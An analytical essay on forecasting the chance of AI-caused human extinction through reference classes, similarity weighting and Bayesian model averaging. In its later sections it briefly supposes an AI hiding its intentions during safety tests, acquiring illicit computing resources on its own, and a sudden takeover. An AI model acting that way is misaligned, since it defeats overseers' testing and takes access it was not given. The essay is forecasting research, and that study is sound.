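Project planners can draw on many completed cases. Flyvbjerg and a co-author have collected data on 2,062 public investment projects in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021). There are no completed cases of superhuman AI yet, so a forecaster has to use cases from other classes, such as species, inventions or asteroids. Those classes can be large, but their members resemble AI much less than one railway resembles another.

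Forecasters also learn less from each case when the outcome either happens or does not. Every completed railway has a cost overrun of some size, so 46 of them are enough for a rough distribution. Human extinction is a yes-or-no outcome, and we cannot tell from a harmless invention how close it came to causing one. With 20 harmless cases, the smallest class Theising allows, the Jeffreys prior from the previous section gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe in the next case and the uniform prior gives 4.5%. The Jeffreys figure would fall to 0.1%, roughly the median sceptic's estimate in the 2023 study, only after 499 harmless cases.

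The lack of feedback is the hardest problem to get around. A planner learns within years whether an uplift was large enough, and the next planner can use a better one. Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes against which to backtest rival classes. They could test their classes on smaller outcomes, such as how many people new technologies killed, but they would again have to extrapolate from small disasters to extinction. They would also need something like Theising's assumption that past relationships will continue to hold, which many people who worry about AI deny.

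Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, call some problems "essentially unique" because little or no relevant distributional information exists, and say that experts must then rely only on information about the case itself. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that unfamiliar technologies make it harder to choose a reference class. Both problems apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

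The direction of any correction is also unclear. Planners adjust cost estimates upwards because they know that these are usually too low, but there is no comparable record for estimates of AI catastrophe. A company assessing the safety of its own AI system is defending its own plan, as the tram's promoters were, so there is reason to suspect that it will understate the risk. Outside forecasters have no such plan to defend, and the planning fallacy is little guide to which way they will err.

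Some parts of the method do not depend on a long record. A forecaster can ask what happened in similar cases before imagining how this one will go, as the curriculum team should have done. The tram case is a good reason to choose the classes and write down why before calculating their rates, and to have someone with no stake in the answer check the choice. Measuring a different quantity can also help, as it did when Freitas-Groff measured shares of resources instead of extinctions.

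Moving an estimate towards the class average when outcomes are hard to predict also seems sound for AI, since nobody has shown that detailed arguments about catastrophe predict it well. But forecasters have no record from which to calculate r, so they have to guess how far to move. They also have no single average to move towards, because the three classes in the running example have such different rates.

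## Weighting classes by the causal features they share with advanced AI

A forecaster who weights the three classes equally gets a prior of 3.55%, the average of 6.69% for more capable species, 3.94% for threatening inventions and 0.0054% for known extinction threats. Weighting them equally assumes that the arrival of humans in Australia, the invention of nuclear weapons and an asteroid impact are equally informative about AI. Few people believe that, but anyone who prefers other weights needs a better reason than a feeling that one comparison fits.

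### Why resemblance is not enough

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it, and in some cases have moons. This is an analogical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Reid's similarities were real, but a planet can have all of them and still have no air or water.

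*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* points out that two things can share many properties without this giving any reason to expect them to share another particular one. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse compared sound with light and separated the similarities between them, such as those between pitch and colour or loudness and brightness, from the causal relations among the properties of each. She proposed that the similarities support a prediction only if they are causally connected to the property being predicted. The philosopher Paul Bartha later added that there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

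A reference class's rate is informative about AI to the extent that the causes of its outcomes are also present in the AI case. Lovallo and Kahneman gave similar advice to companies in a 2003 article quoted in *The outside view*. They imagine a manager planning a plant that will use a new processing technology to make olefins, a family of industrial chemicals. The obvious reference class is other olefin plants. Plants that used new technology to make other chemicals may be a better guide, because using a new technology may affect the outcome more than the product does.

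People often choose comparisons on weaker grounds than shared causal features. McKinsey Quarterly describes an experiment in which Stanford students played State Department officials responding to a fictional act of aggression. Cues that recalled the run-up to the Second World War made them more willing to use force, and cues that recalled Vietnam made them more inclined to stay out, even though neither war had any real similarity to the situation.

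*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials compared the site only with Milford Haven in Britain, which they considered the most similar. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

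A forecaster who looks for causes still has to decide how broadly to describe them. Hunting helped kill off the megafauna, but a superhuman AI would not hunt people for food, so on a narrow description the cause is absent. Freitas-Groff prefers a broader description, treating hunting, disease and over-harvesting as ways in which a species expands into an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours, which an AI could also do.

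A commenter on *Surface analogies and deep causes* defends this kind of move, arguing that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a shared causal structure to someone who thinks in different abstractions. *The Outside View's Domain* gives the opposing case in an invented dialogue. A character complains that Kahneman generalised over things almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato generalises across processes with different internal mechanisms.

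Some evidence counts against the broad description. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. If greater intelligence were enough to give one species that control over another, chimpanzees should have had it.

### The similarity-weighted frequency

Once a forecaster has judged how similar each past case is to the new one, there is a simple way to turn those judgements into a probability:

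p = Σ sᵢxᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity of case i to the new case, and xᵢ is 1 if a catastrophe followed and 0 if it did not. Suppose a doctor has treated 100 patients, 3 of whom had a complication. Five closely resemble a new patient, and one of those five had the complication. The rate is 3% among all patients and 20% among the close matches. If the doctor gives the five a similarity of 1 and the other 95 a similarity of 0.1, the estimate is (1 + 0.2)/(5 + 9.5), or 8.3%.

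*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) points out that the formula includes two familiar methods as special cases. It gives the overall base rate when all similarities are equal, and the rate in the narrowest class when every case that differs from the new one gets zero weight. The life insurer with no customers identical to Alice could choose weights between these extremes, counting all its customers but giving more weight to those most like her.

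Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two main assumptions, or axioms:

- *Invariance*: the order of the cases makes no difference. If recent cases matter more, the date should be one of the features.
- *Concatenation*: the probabilities a person assigns after seeing two databases together lie between those the person would assign after seeing each one alone.

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) illustrates the idea behind concatenation with the example of Mary, who asks two doctors about an operation. The doctors reason in the same way but have worked in different hospitals, and both think success is more likely than failure. If Mary sees no need for them to pool their records, she implicitly accepts that the combined records would support the same conclusion.

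Billot and colleagues prove that, given these axioms and a technical condition, the person's probabilities must be a similarity-weighted average of the probabilities that individual cases suggest. Wang (2019) extended the result to situations where several cases suggest the same probabilities. To get the version above, in which each case counts as 0 or 1, Billot and colleagues also assume that an outcome nobody has observed gets a probability of zero and that swapping the names of the outcomes swaps their probabilities.

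The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, every belief is a point on a line, and requiring one point to lie between two others is too weak a condition to determine the formula. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler derived the two-outcome version separately.

The assumption about unobserved outcomes is a problem for AI, because it would make the risk from inventions zero. Billot and colleagues intended the formula for large databases and accept that it can be unreasonable for small ones. A forecaster can instead use the more general version, in which each entry contributes a probability, and enter each class once, with its rate. This also prevents a class from dominating just because it has many members. If 81 inventions and eight great ape species counted as separate cases, each equally similar to AI, inventions would get about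 ten times as much weight as species.

The axioms don't specify how similar any two cases are. Gilboa and colleagues propose estimating this from data. They describe each case by a set of features, predict its outcome from the other cases, and choose the feature weights that minimize the squared errors. This could work for surgical patients but not for human extinction, because every past outcome is 0, so any set of weights predicts 0 and fits perfectly. Adding the extinctions of other species helps little. Humans are responsible for most of the extinctions in Freitas-Groff's species class, so almost any trait unique to humans would fit the data, including both long-term planning and cooking.

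Gilboa and colleagues also warn against using the formula when there is a trend. Suppose an event happens 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time at four successive levels of some variable. Most people would expect 50% at the fifth level, but a weighted average of the four rates cannot exceed 40%. Likewise, no weighting of the three classes can produce a prior above 6.69%. A forecaster who thinks that danger grows with intelligence, and that AI will surpass humans by more than humans surpassed mammoths, has to raise the prior separately.

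They also warn about cases that affect one another. Countries learn from one war and behave differently before the next, so the frequency of past wars can be misleading. Inventions may have the same problem, since governments that have dealt with nuclear weapons may treat later dangers differently.

### Two tests of similarity weighting

Green and Armstrong tested a procedure called structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and asked experts to choose among three to six possible outcomes. Some experts just predicted an outcome. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as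 the forecast.

These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for chance. They did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy was 56% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and 38% when only one. It reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, though that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

After listing their analogies, the experts made their own predictions, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where their analogies did not support their prediction, they were right 25% of the time, whereas the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

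This is fairly good evidence for listing comparisons before making a forecast, but it does not support weighting them. When Green and Armstrong added up the similarity ratings for each outcome and chose the highest total, accuracy fell to 39%. Simply counting the analogies gave 40%. The best results came from using only each expert's closest analogy. The study covered only eight conflicts and did not randomly assign experts to methods, so even the main result is uncertain.

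Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, report more favourable results from a study of private-equity investments, in which building a reference class worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes an exercise of this kind at a private-equity company. The team expected a return of about 50% on a current investment, then compared it with other categories of investment and found that the most similar ones had returned less than half that.

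Their other test used similarity ratings to forecast film revenues more accurately than regression models did. Lovallo explains the method in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. Participants saw a poster and a one- or two-line description, then rated the film's similarity to 40 others with related genres, actors and story lines. When the researchers added these ratings to standard variables such as the budget, the average error was 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by about 100% and that he usually relied on one comparison, or two at most. The regression models are a fairer benchmark than this anecdote.

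The film ratings came from surface features, but audiences choose films partly by the poster, the stars and the story, so these features help to cause the outcome. The film result therefore need not count against weighting by causes. Nobody has shown that overall resemblance works as well for events like an AI catastrophe. Neither test compared causal similarity with other kinds of similarity, so the case for weighting by causes still rests mainly on the philosophical argument.

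### Scoring the three classes

Suppose the forecaster in the running example expects superhuman AI to pursue goals, be more capable than humans and act quickly. The forecaster also expects humans to design it and to have some chance to correct their mistakes. The forecaster can then score each class from 0 to 2 on how well it matches AI on each of these features.

| Feature of advanced AI | More capable species | Threatening inventions | Known extinction threats |
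|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a capability advantage | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans design it | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Humans can correct errors | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Acts quickly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Known threats get 1 for goals because bioterrorists have goals but asteroids do not. They also get 1 for design because people could engineer a pathogen. Species get 1 for speed because humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, which was still fast by evolutionary standards. All of these scores are debatable.

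If weights are proportional to the totals, the prior is (5 × 6.69% + 5 × 3.94% + 4 × 0.0054%)/14, or 3.80%, close to the 3.55% from equal weights. Gilboa and colleagues instead use an exponential function, which makes similarity fall off faster as cases become less alike. In a simplified version, each point a class loses divides its weight by about 2.7, which gives a prior of 4.49%.

The forecaster can now change the list of features and see how much the prior moves:

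| Feature list | Proportional weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| All five features | 3.80% | 4.49% |
| Without goals | 3.62% | 3.81% |
| Without capability advantage | 3.32% | 3.22% |
| Without human design | 4.12% | 5.69% |
| Without error correction | 3.77% | 4.81% |
| Without speed | 4.25% | 4.98% |
| With "the potential victims are human" added | 3.39% | 3.22% |

The added feature comes from Freitas-Groff's observation that the harder humans are to wipe out, the less likely any particular threat is to do it. Inventions and known threats score 2 on this feature, and species score 0 because the victims in that class were other animals.

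With proportional weights, no single change to the list of features moves the prior by more than half a percentage point. The rates matter more. Using the rate of 0.61% per invention instead of the class mean of 3.94% lowers the prior from 3.80% to 2.61%. With exponential weights, the prior is more sensitive to the list, and removing human design raises it by more than a percentage point.

Project forecasters have found the same sensitivity. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) describes a study that regrouped US transit projects by features such as track length, number of stations and the share of the line underground. The new groups had different distributions of costs and delays, which implied different contingencies. The study left costs and schedules out of the grouping so that past outcomes could not influence which projects counted as similar. The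 post recommends that forecasters justify their criteria and report how the results change under other criteria.

### Freitas-Groff's weights and overlapping estimates

Freitas-Groff began with equal weights, not a list of features, and occasionally made an exception when one comparison seemed much stronger. He gave the most weight to more capable species, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes.

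He favours species partly because this comparison already influences how people think about superhuman AI. His more substantial reason is that most arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general. One such argument, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. If so, the argument should also apply to intelligent animals, and their record is a partial test of it. He has no strong view on whether the species figures are too high or too low for AI. They could be too low because AI may be far more intelligent than any animal, or too high because humans design it.

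He includes known threats because the case for AI risk rests largely on intuitive arguments, so it makes sense to look at other things that people have argued could cause extinction. But he accepts that an AI with goals is probably more dangerous than an accident such as an asteroid strike.

He gives inventions little weight, even though he says this may be the class to which superhuman AI most obviously belongs. This makes sense if weight should depend on shared causes, because whatever made past inventions safe may not make AI safe, even though AI is also an invention. He also has doubts about the data, because deciding which inventions were threatening is subjective.

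His average across the classes is 3.75% over fifty years. The species mean is 6.69%, so species can have at most about 56% of the total weight, and less if the classes with intermediate rates carry significant weight.

Freitas-Groff discounts figures that repeat one another, so a class doesn't gain influence just because someone has measured it in several ways. He has figures for megafauna by species, by genus and with medium-sized mammals included, but they mostly cover the same extinctions. Suppose a forecaster entered these as three classes, each with the species mean of 6.69%, and gave each the same weight as inventions and as known threats. The prior would rise from 3.55% to 4.80% with almost no new evidence. Freitas-Groff reduces the weights in proportion, so that three versions of one estimate count as one.

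Most estimates overlap only partly. Under a standard statistical formula, k equally correlated estimates are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, the three megafauna figures count as 1.5 independent estimates and the prior is 3.99%. For AI, the forecaster would have to guess ρ. Classes can also overlap with each other. Engineered pathogens, for example, are both an invention and a known threat.

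### Analogies picked to suit a conclusion

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, objects to most analogies used in arguments about AI risk. He thinks people tend to pick comparisons that suit a conclusion they already hold, and that a vivid comparison can make people think they have a credible model of AI when they don't. Green and Armstrong similarly suspected that forecasters in general would find one analogy that supported their view and then stop looking.

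A formal procedure does not necessarily solve this. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". They planned to search the literature, ask experts with different viewpoints to suggest analogies, and screen the suggestions against stated criteria. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". One concern is the wording of the question, since a search for past cases of "alarm" is likely to turn up more false alarms than correct warnings. Similarly, someone who looks for precedents for "AI panic" will find different cases from someone who looks for precedents for "losing control to a superior intelligence".

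One reply to Barnett is that a published list of features is easier to criticise than an analogy. A critic who doubts that AI will pursue goals can change that row, recalculate the prior, and still accept the other four rows. Freitas-Groff replies similarly to the complaint that reference-class forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side argues from the class it favours. Even then, he says, readers can see which classes someone must rely on to get a high or low number.

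This reply is sound but incomplete, because people can also pick features to suit a conclusion. With proportional weights, a forecaster who listed only goals and capability advantage would get 5.35%, and one who listed only human design and error correction would get 3.15%. Forecasters could agree on features and scores before anyone sees the result, as Lovallo advises teams to do with reference cases. That is harder for AI, because most people who would choose the features already know roughly what each class implies.

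### Disputed theory in the weights

Weighting classes by their causal features brings the disagreement about AI into the prior. Two of the main things sceptics and worried researchers disagree about are whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and whether people will be able to correct them. A forecaster has to take a position on both to score these features, although the outside view was meant to start from something less contested.

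In the example, the prior depends only modestly on which features a forecaster thinks AI will have. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI will have no goals of its own and no general advantage over humans. The totals become 1 for species, 9 for inventions and 6 for known threats, and the prior is 2.64% with proportional weights. A worried forecaster accepts the original table except on error correction, where they think people will get no second chance. The totals become 7, 3 and 6, and the prior is 3.67%. The two disagree about three of the five features, but their priors differ by a factor of only 1.4.

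The worried forecaster's belief that nobody can correct a superhuman AI lowers the prior from 3.80% to 3.67%, even though it should make AI seem more dangerous. This happens because nobody can undo an asteroid strike either, so known threats gain weight, and their rate is extremely low. With exponential weights, the same belief raises the prior from 4.49% to 4.88%. The formula measures how much AI resembles each class, and a feature that makes AI more dangerous may also make it resemble a class with a low rate.

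Scoring features can also lead to double counting. A forecaster might give the species class extra weight because AI will pursue goals, and later triple the odds of catastrophe for the same reason. To avoid this, the forecaster could score only the features that both sides accept and treat the disputed ones as evidence afterwards. But leaving out disputed features can favor one side. If human design were the only feature on the list, the species class would get no weight and the prior would fall to 2.63%.

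## Bayesian model averaging and whether evidence can move the weights

A forecaster who scores features sets the weights by judgement and doesn't update them. Bayesian model averaging also starts with weights set by judgement, but then raises or lowers each model's weight according to how well the model predicted the data. With enough data, the starting weights hardly matter. For AI, people disagree about whether any evidence available before a catastrophe could move the weights much.

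### How the averaging works

A model, in this sense, is anything that assigns probabilities to what people might observe. The combined probability is the sum over models of each model's prediction times its weight:

P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | model k, data) × P(model k | data)

The weight is proportional to the model's starting weight times the probability it gave to the data:

P(model k | data) ∝ P(model k) × P(data | model k)

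The forecaster then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose two models start at 50% each, and one gave a 60% chance to what happened while the other gave it 20%. Their weights become 75% and 25%.

*Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) recommends the method because analysts usually pick one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) goes through one of that paper's examples, a trial of a drug for a chronic liver disease. The data cover 304 patients, 123 of whom died. Each model uses a different selection from 15 variables that might predict survival, including age, several blood measurements and the drug itself.

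The best model received only 17% of the weight, so an analyst who used it alone would have ignored the models that held the other 83%. The model that two earlier statisticians had chosen received 5%. Models that included oedema, a swelling caused by fluid, together received 84%, so the method gives an 84% probability that oedema helps to predict survival.

To test the method, the researchers fitted the models to part of the data and predicted the rest. Of the patients whom model averaging classed as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 72% for the single best model and 75% for a model chosen by a standard selection procedure. In a comment published alongside the paper by Hoeting and colleagues, the statistician David Draper calls this "hardly a rousing victory" for the method and points out that each figure has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

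The improvement in prediction may be small, but the data clearly affected the weights. They could do so because 123 patients had died and some models had assigned those deaths a higher probability than others had, whereas there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes.

### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models of AI risk. The pessimistic model has a hazard of 1% a year, meaning that each year has a 1% chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. The optimistic model has a hazard of 0.001% a year. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe.

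The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, under the pessimistic model and 99.99% under the optimistic one. Observing ten such years therefore lowers the pessimistic model's weight only from 50% to 0.904/(0.904 + 0.9999), or about 47.5%.

| Quiet years | Weight on the pessimistic model | Average hazard per year | Chance of catastrophe in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
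| 0 | 50% | 0.50% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 0.48% | 18.8% |
| 50 | 37.7% | 0.38% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 0.27% | 10.6% |
| 460 | 1.0% | 0.011% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

About 460 years without a catastrophe would produce a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the optimistic model. A single catastrophe would be enough to decide between the models, because it would be a thousand times more probable under the pessimistic one, but if it were human extinction, nobody would be left to update the weights.

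The three classes in the running example imply lower hazards, so quiet years shift the weights among them even more slowly. If the risk is constant over the fifty years, the annual rates are roughly 0.14% for more capable species, 0.08% for threatening inventions and 0.0001% for known extinction threats. Ten quiet years after the arrival of superhuman AI would lower the equally weighted prior for the following fifty years from 3.55% to 3.53%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 between more capable species and known extinction threats would take about 3,300 quiet years.

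### Why the average hazard falls

The average hazard across the models falls as years pass without a catastrophe, even though the hazard within each model stays constant. Ord (2023) explains this in *The Lindy Effect* with a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The longer a particle lasts without decaying, the longer an observer should expect it to continue lasting. The particle has not become more robust, but its survival is evidence against a short half-life.

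Ord considers a hazard that is initially equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. As the time t without the event grows, the average hazard approaches 1/t. This gives the same forecast as Sevilla and Erdil's rule for events that have not yet happened.

The result depends heavily on the starting distribution. If the hazard can take any value up to 1% a year, its average starts at 0.5%, as it does with the two models above. After 1,000 quiet years the average is still about 0.1%, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table, because the range includes hazards such as 0.1%, which are quite compatible with that record. The forecaster with two models has ruled out 1% and is left with only 0.001%.

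Ord also finds that the average hazard keeps falling indefinitely only if hazards arbitrarily close to zero are possible. The effect persists if the hazard in each model grows as a power of time, but disappears if it grows exponentially. This may be why very old people do not have long lives ahead of them, since human mortality rises exponentially in later life. If the danger from AI grows exponentially as the systems improve, a long record without catastrophe would not be very reassuring. The calculation also assumes that people may count their own survival as evidence, which some work on selection effects disputes.

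### Quiet years before superhuman AI

All of this assumes that the catastrophe could have happened during the quiet years. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes a constant risk, under which the chance of survival falls exponentially, from a transition risk, which reduces it once, at a single moment. If the danger comes with the arrival of superhuman AI, the quiet years before it are no evidence of how great the danger will be. Those years were equally probable under both models, so the weights stay at 50%.

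The same holds if nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive. The pessimistic hazard of 1% a year could come from a 10% chance of arrival in a given year and a 10% chance that the AI then causes a catastrophe. The optimistic hazard could come from the same 10% chance of arrival and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Under both models, the probability that superhuman AI does not arrive in a given year is 90%. A run of years without it is a reason to expect it later, but is not evidence about how dangerous it will be.

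Counting smaller harms from existing systems does not avoid this problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a figure extrapolated from deaths so far would describe current AI, not the future technology that people worry about.

### The argument that evidence cannot separate the frameworks

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post from February 2026, argues that the problem goes well beyond quiet years. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would produce roughly the same figure from the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen one, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it and make the estimates from different frameworks converge.

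According to the post, a framework that predicts AI catastrophe and one that predicts safety can both account for everything that has happened in AI so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and people end up with roughly the odds they started with. The post calls this evidential screening.

The post argues that averaging over many moderate models may not dilute the extreme ones, because rival frameworks disagree about whole groups of models. It borrows a rule from algorithmic information theory in which each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its starting weight. The length of a description depends on the language used, and the post treats each framework as a language in which some futures take few bits to describe and others take many.

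Suppose high-risk models give a 50% chance of catastrophe and low-risk models give 1%. In one framework, the high-risk group takes ten fewer bits to describe than the low-risk group, which makes its weight 1,024 times greater. In the other framework, the low-risk group has that advantage. If the evidence is equally likely under both groups, the first framework's average is 49.95% and the second's is 1.05%, so the choice of framework can move the estimate across nearly the whole range between 1% and 50%.

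The post adds that the same event can push two frameworks in opposite directions. In its hypothetical example, an AI company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers do not know about. People who think AI is hard to control take this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control, and raise their estimate of the risk. People who see AI development as risky but worthwhile surgery could take it as a warning that will prompt governments to regulate in time, and lower their estimate. If enough of the evidence is like this, more of it will not bring the two sides together.

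Another part of the argument is that nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" by watching for a finite time, because humanity might recover later. This is a fair objection to some definitions of existential catastrophe, but it hardly applies to the outcome in the running example, human extinction within fifty years.

### What the argument assumes

The mathematics in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* assumes that no achievable evidence can favour one group of models over the other by more than a small amount. If so, the starting weights will obviously dominate. But the post includes this assumption in its definition of evidential screening rather than deriving it from anything about AI.

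The condition fails for some simple models. If superhuman AI poses a constant hazard, a thousand years without a catastrophe after its arrival would favour the optimistic model above by about 23,000 to 1. The post claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the starting weights. This is true for models that put all the danger in a transition that has not happened yet, and for models designed to make the same predictions about everything until the catastrophe.

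Anyone can construct two models that fit all evidence before 2050 equally well by taking one that fits the record and adding a catastrophe in 2050 to make the other. One could do the same for a bridge that engineers consider sound by adding a collapse in 2050. People don't take that prediction seriously because nothing they know about bridges suggests a cause. For AI, people do propose causes, such as training that gives a system the wrong goals. Those proposals usually imply something about what researchers should see along the way, so the models people actually believe in may not fit the evidence equally well.

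The post also assumes the size of the disagreement between frameworks. It says that translating one framework into the other would take a great many bits, but it doesn't measure how many. With an advantage of two bits in each direction instead of ten, the averages in the example would be 40.2% and 10.8%, still far apart, but ordinary evidence could bring them together much more easily.

Two people with different beliefs about causes can update in opposite directions on the same event without either being inconsistent. But a forecaster who averages the frameworks also updates the weights on them, and that update depends on how probable the event was under each framework.

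Suppose an alarmed framework starts at a 20% risk and a relaxed one at 1%, with equal weights, for an average of 10.5%. After the exploits come to light, the alarmed estimate rises to 22% and the relaxed one falls to 0.8%. If the alarmed framework had given the event an 80% chance and the relaxed one 40%, the alarmed framework now has two thirds of the weight and the average rises to 14.9%. If those predictions were swapped, the average would fall to 7.9%.

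The laws of probability also rule out treating every outcome as reassuring. If the relaxed framework gave the exploits a 40% chance, and its estimate would fall from 1% to 0.8% if they appeared, then its estimate has to rise to about 1.13% if they do not.

### What the three defaults predict

Applying this to the three classes in the running example is harder, because a base rate alone doesn't imply anything about software flaws, so a forecaster first has to add some theory to each class. Under the species default, a forecaster might expect a newcomer with greater abilities to soon do things the existing species cannot, which would make the exploits fairly likely. But the inventions default could lead to the same expectation, since finding flaws is a useful task for a tool. The record of asteroids and pandemics has little bearing on whether such exploits would appear.

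Suppose the forecaster gives the exploits a 60% chance of appearing under species, 40% under inventions and 50% under known threats. After they appear, the weights are 40%, 27% and 33%, and the prior rises from 3.55% to 3.73%. If the forecaster had swapped the first two predictions, the prior would have fallen to 3.36%. The exploits are weak evidence about which class to use, and a forecaster who chooses the predictions after seeing them can make the prior rise or fall.

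How companies and governments respond to AI's flaws would be more informative. If AI is like earlier feared inventions, we would expect companies to repair the flaws and governments to respond before the damage becomes extreme. If it is more like the arrival of humans among the megafauna, we would expect the response to be too slow or to fail. People could write down both predictions in advance and check them within a few years.

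### Evidence from events short of catastrophe

The February post ends with a similar proposal, in which rival camps choose an event that would have to come before a catastrophe and agree in advance that seeing it would raise the estimated risk. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

Such events can be much more informative than survival. Suppose the pessimistic model gives a 10% chance of such an event in any year, and the optimistic model gives 1%. If one happens in the first year, the pessimistic model's weight rises from 50% to 91%. If none happens for ten years, its weight falls to about 28%, whereas ten years without a catastrophe would lower it only to 47.5%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 takes about 48 years without such an event, compared with 460 years without a catastrophe, and forecasters could reach it sooner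 by watching for several kinds of event.

Misbehaviour in safety tests, serious incidents and the reactions of companies and regulators could all move the weights, but often further in one direction than the other. If a dangerous system would hide its intentions during testing, the pessimistic model also predicts good behaviour in most tests. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that a test catches serious misbehaviour, and the optimistic model gives 1%. Catching some would multiply the odds on the pessimistic model by five, but a clean test would reduce them by only about 4%. A long series of clean tests would also reduce the odds less than the same number of independent tests would, because a system that can fool one test can probably fool similar ones.

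This is a good answer to the claim that no evidence can separate the frameworks, although it doesn't show that they will converge soon. The likelihood ratios in these examples are made up. To get real ones, people on both sides would have to assign a probability to each event, and many accounts of AI catastrophe are not specific enough for that. An account in which AI systems seem safe until a sudden takeover would also fit almost any result.

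### When no model on the list is true

Even with good evidence, the weights are awkward to interpret. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005), in *BMA*, describe a model's weight as the probability that it is correct, given that one of the models considered is correct. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive* (2024), standard software also assumes that one of the models is correct, and usually starts with a neutral prior over those models.

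Statisticians call a setting M-closed when the true model is on the analyst's list, and M-open when the analyst knows it is missing and cannot write it down. AI seems to belong in the M-open setting, because superhuman AI is not a mammal species or an asteroid, and its true hazard probably doesn't match the rate for any of the reference classes.

In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) simulated data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and used model averaging to weight eight candidate curves, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulated, model averaging put all the weight on the curve centred on 3, which was the closest candidate but still wrong.

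Model averaging over the two hazards can fail in the same way. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1% a year and a forecaster could watch very many worlds. Model averaging would eventually settle on the optimistic model, whose hazard is a hundred times too low. The pessimistic model's hazard is only ten times too high, but that model fits the record even worse because it predicts so many catastrophes that never happen.

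Listing a model twice also distorts the result. When Yao and colleagues added copies of the curve centred on 4, model averaging gave that curve more weight and its predictions got worse. A forecaster who enters the megafauna as three separate classes has the same problem. Other statisticians have proposed starting weights that compensate for such duplicates, much as Freitas-Groff discounts overlapping figures.

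Hoeting and colleagues were less worried about incomplete lists. As Sroka and colleagues summarize their view, the method's basic principles still apply in the M-open setting, where model uncertainty may be even greater and so more important to include. Both views have some merit. Averaging several imperfect models can easily be better than trusting one of them, but this doesn't make the weights the probabilities that the models are true.

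### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend an alternative called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest and records the probability it gives to the missing one. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst looks for the set of weights that maximises

Σ log(Σ wₖ × pₖ(observation i | the other observations))

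where wₖ is the weight on model k, pₖ is the probability it gave, and the weights add up to 1. No model on the list has to be true. In the bell-curve example, stacking mixes several candidates, and copies of a candidate make no difference to the combined forecast. For the forecaster watching many worlds, it would put about 10% of the weight on the pessimistic hazard and 90% on the optimistic one, which gives the correct average of 0.1%.

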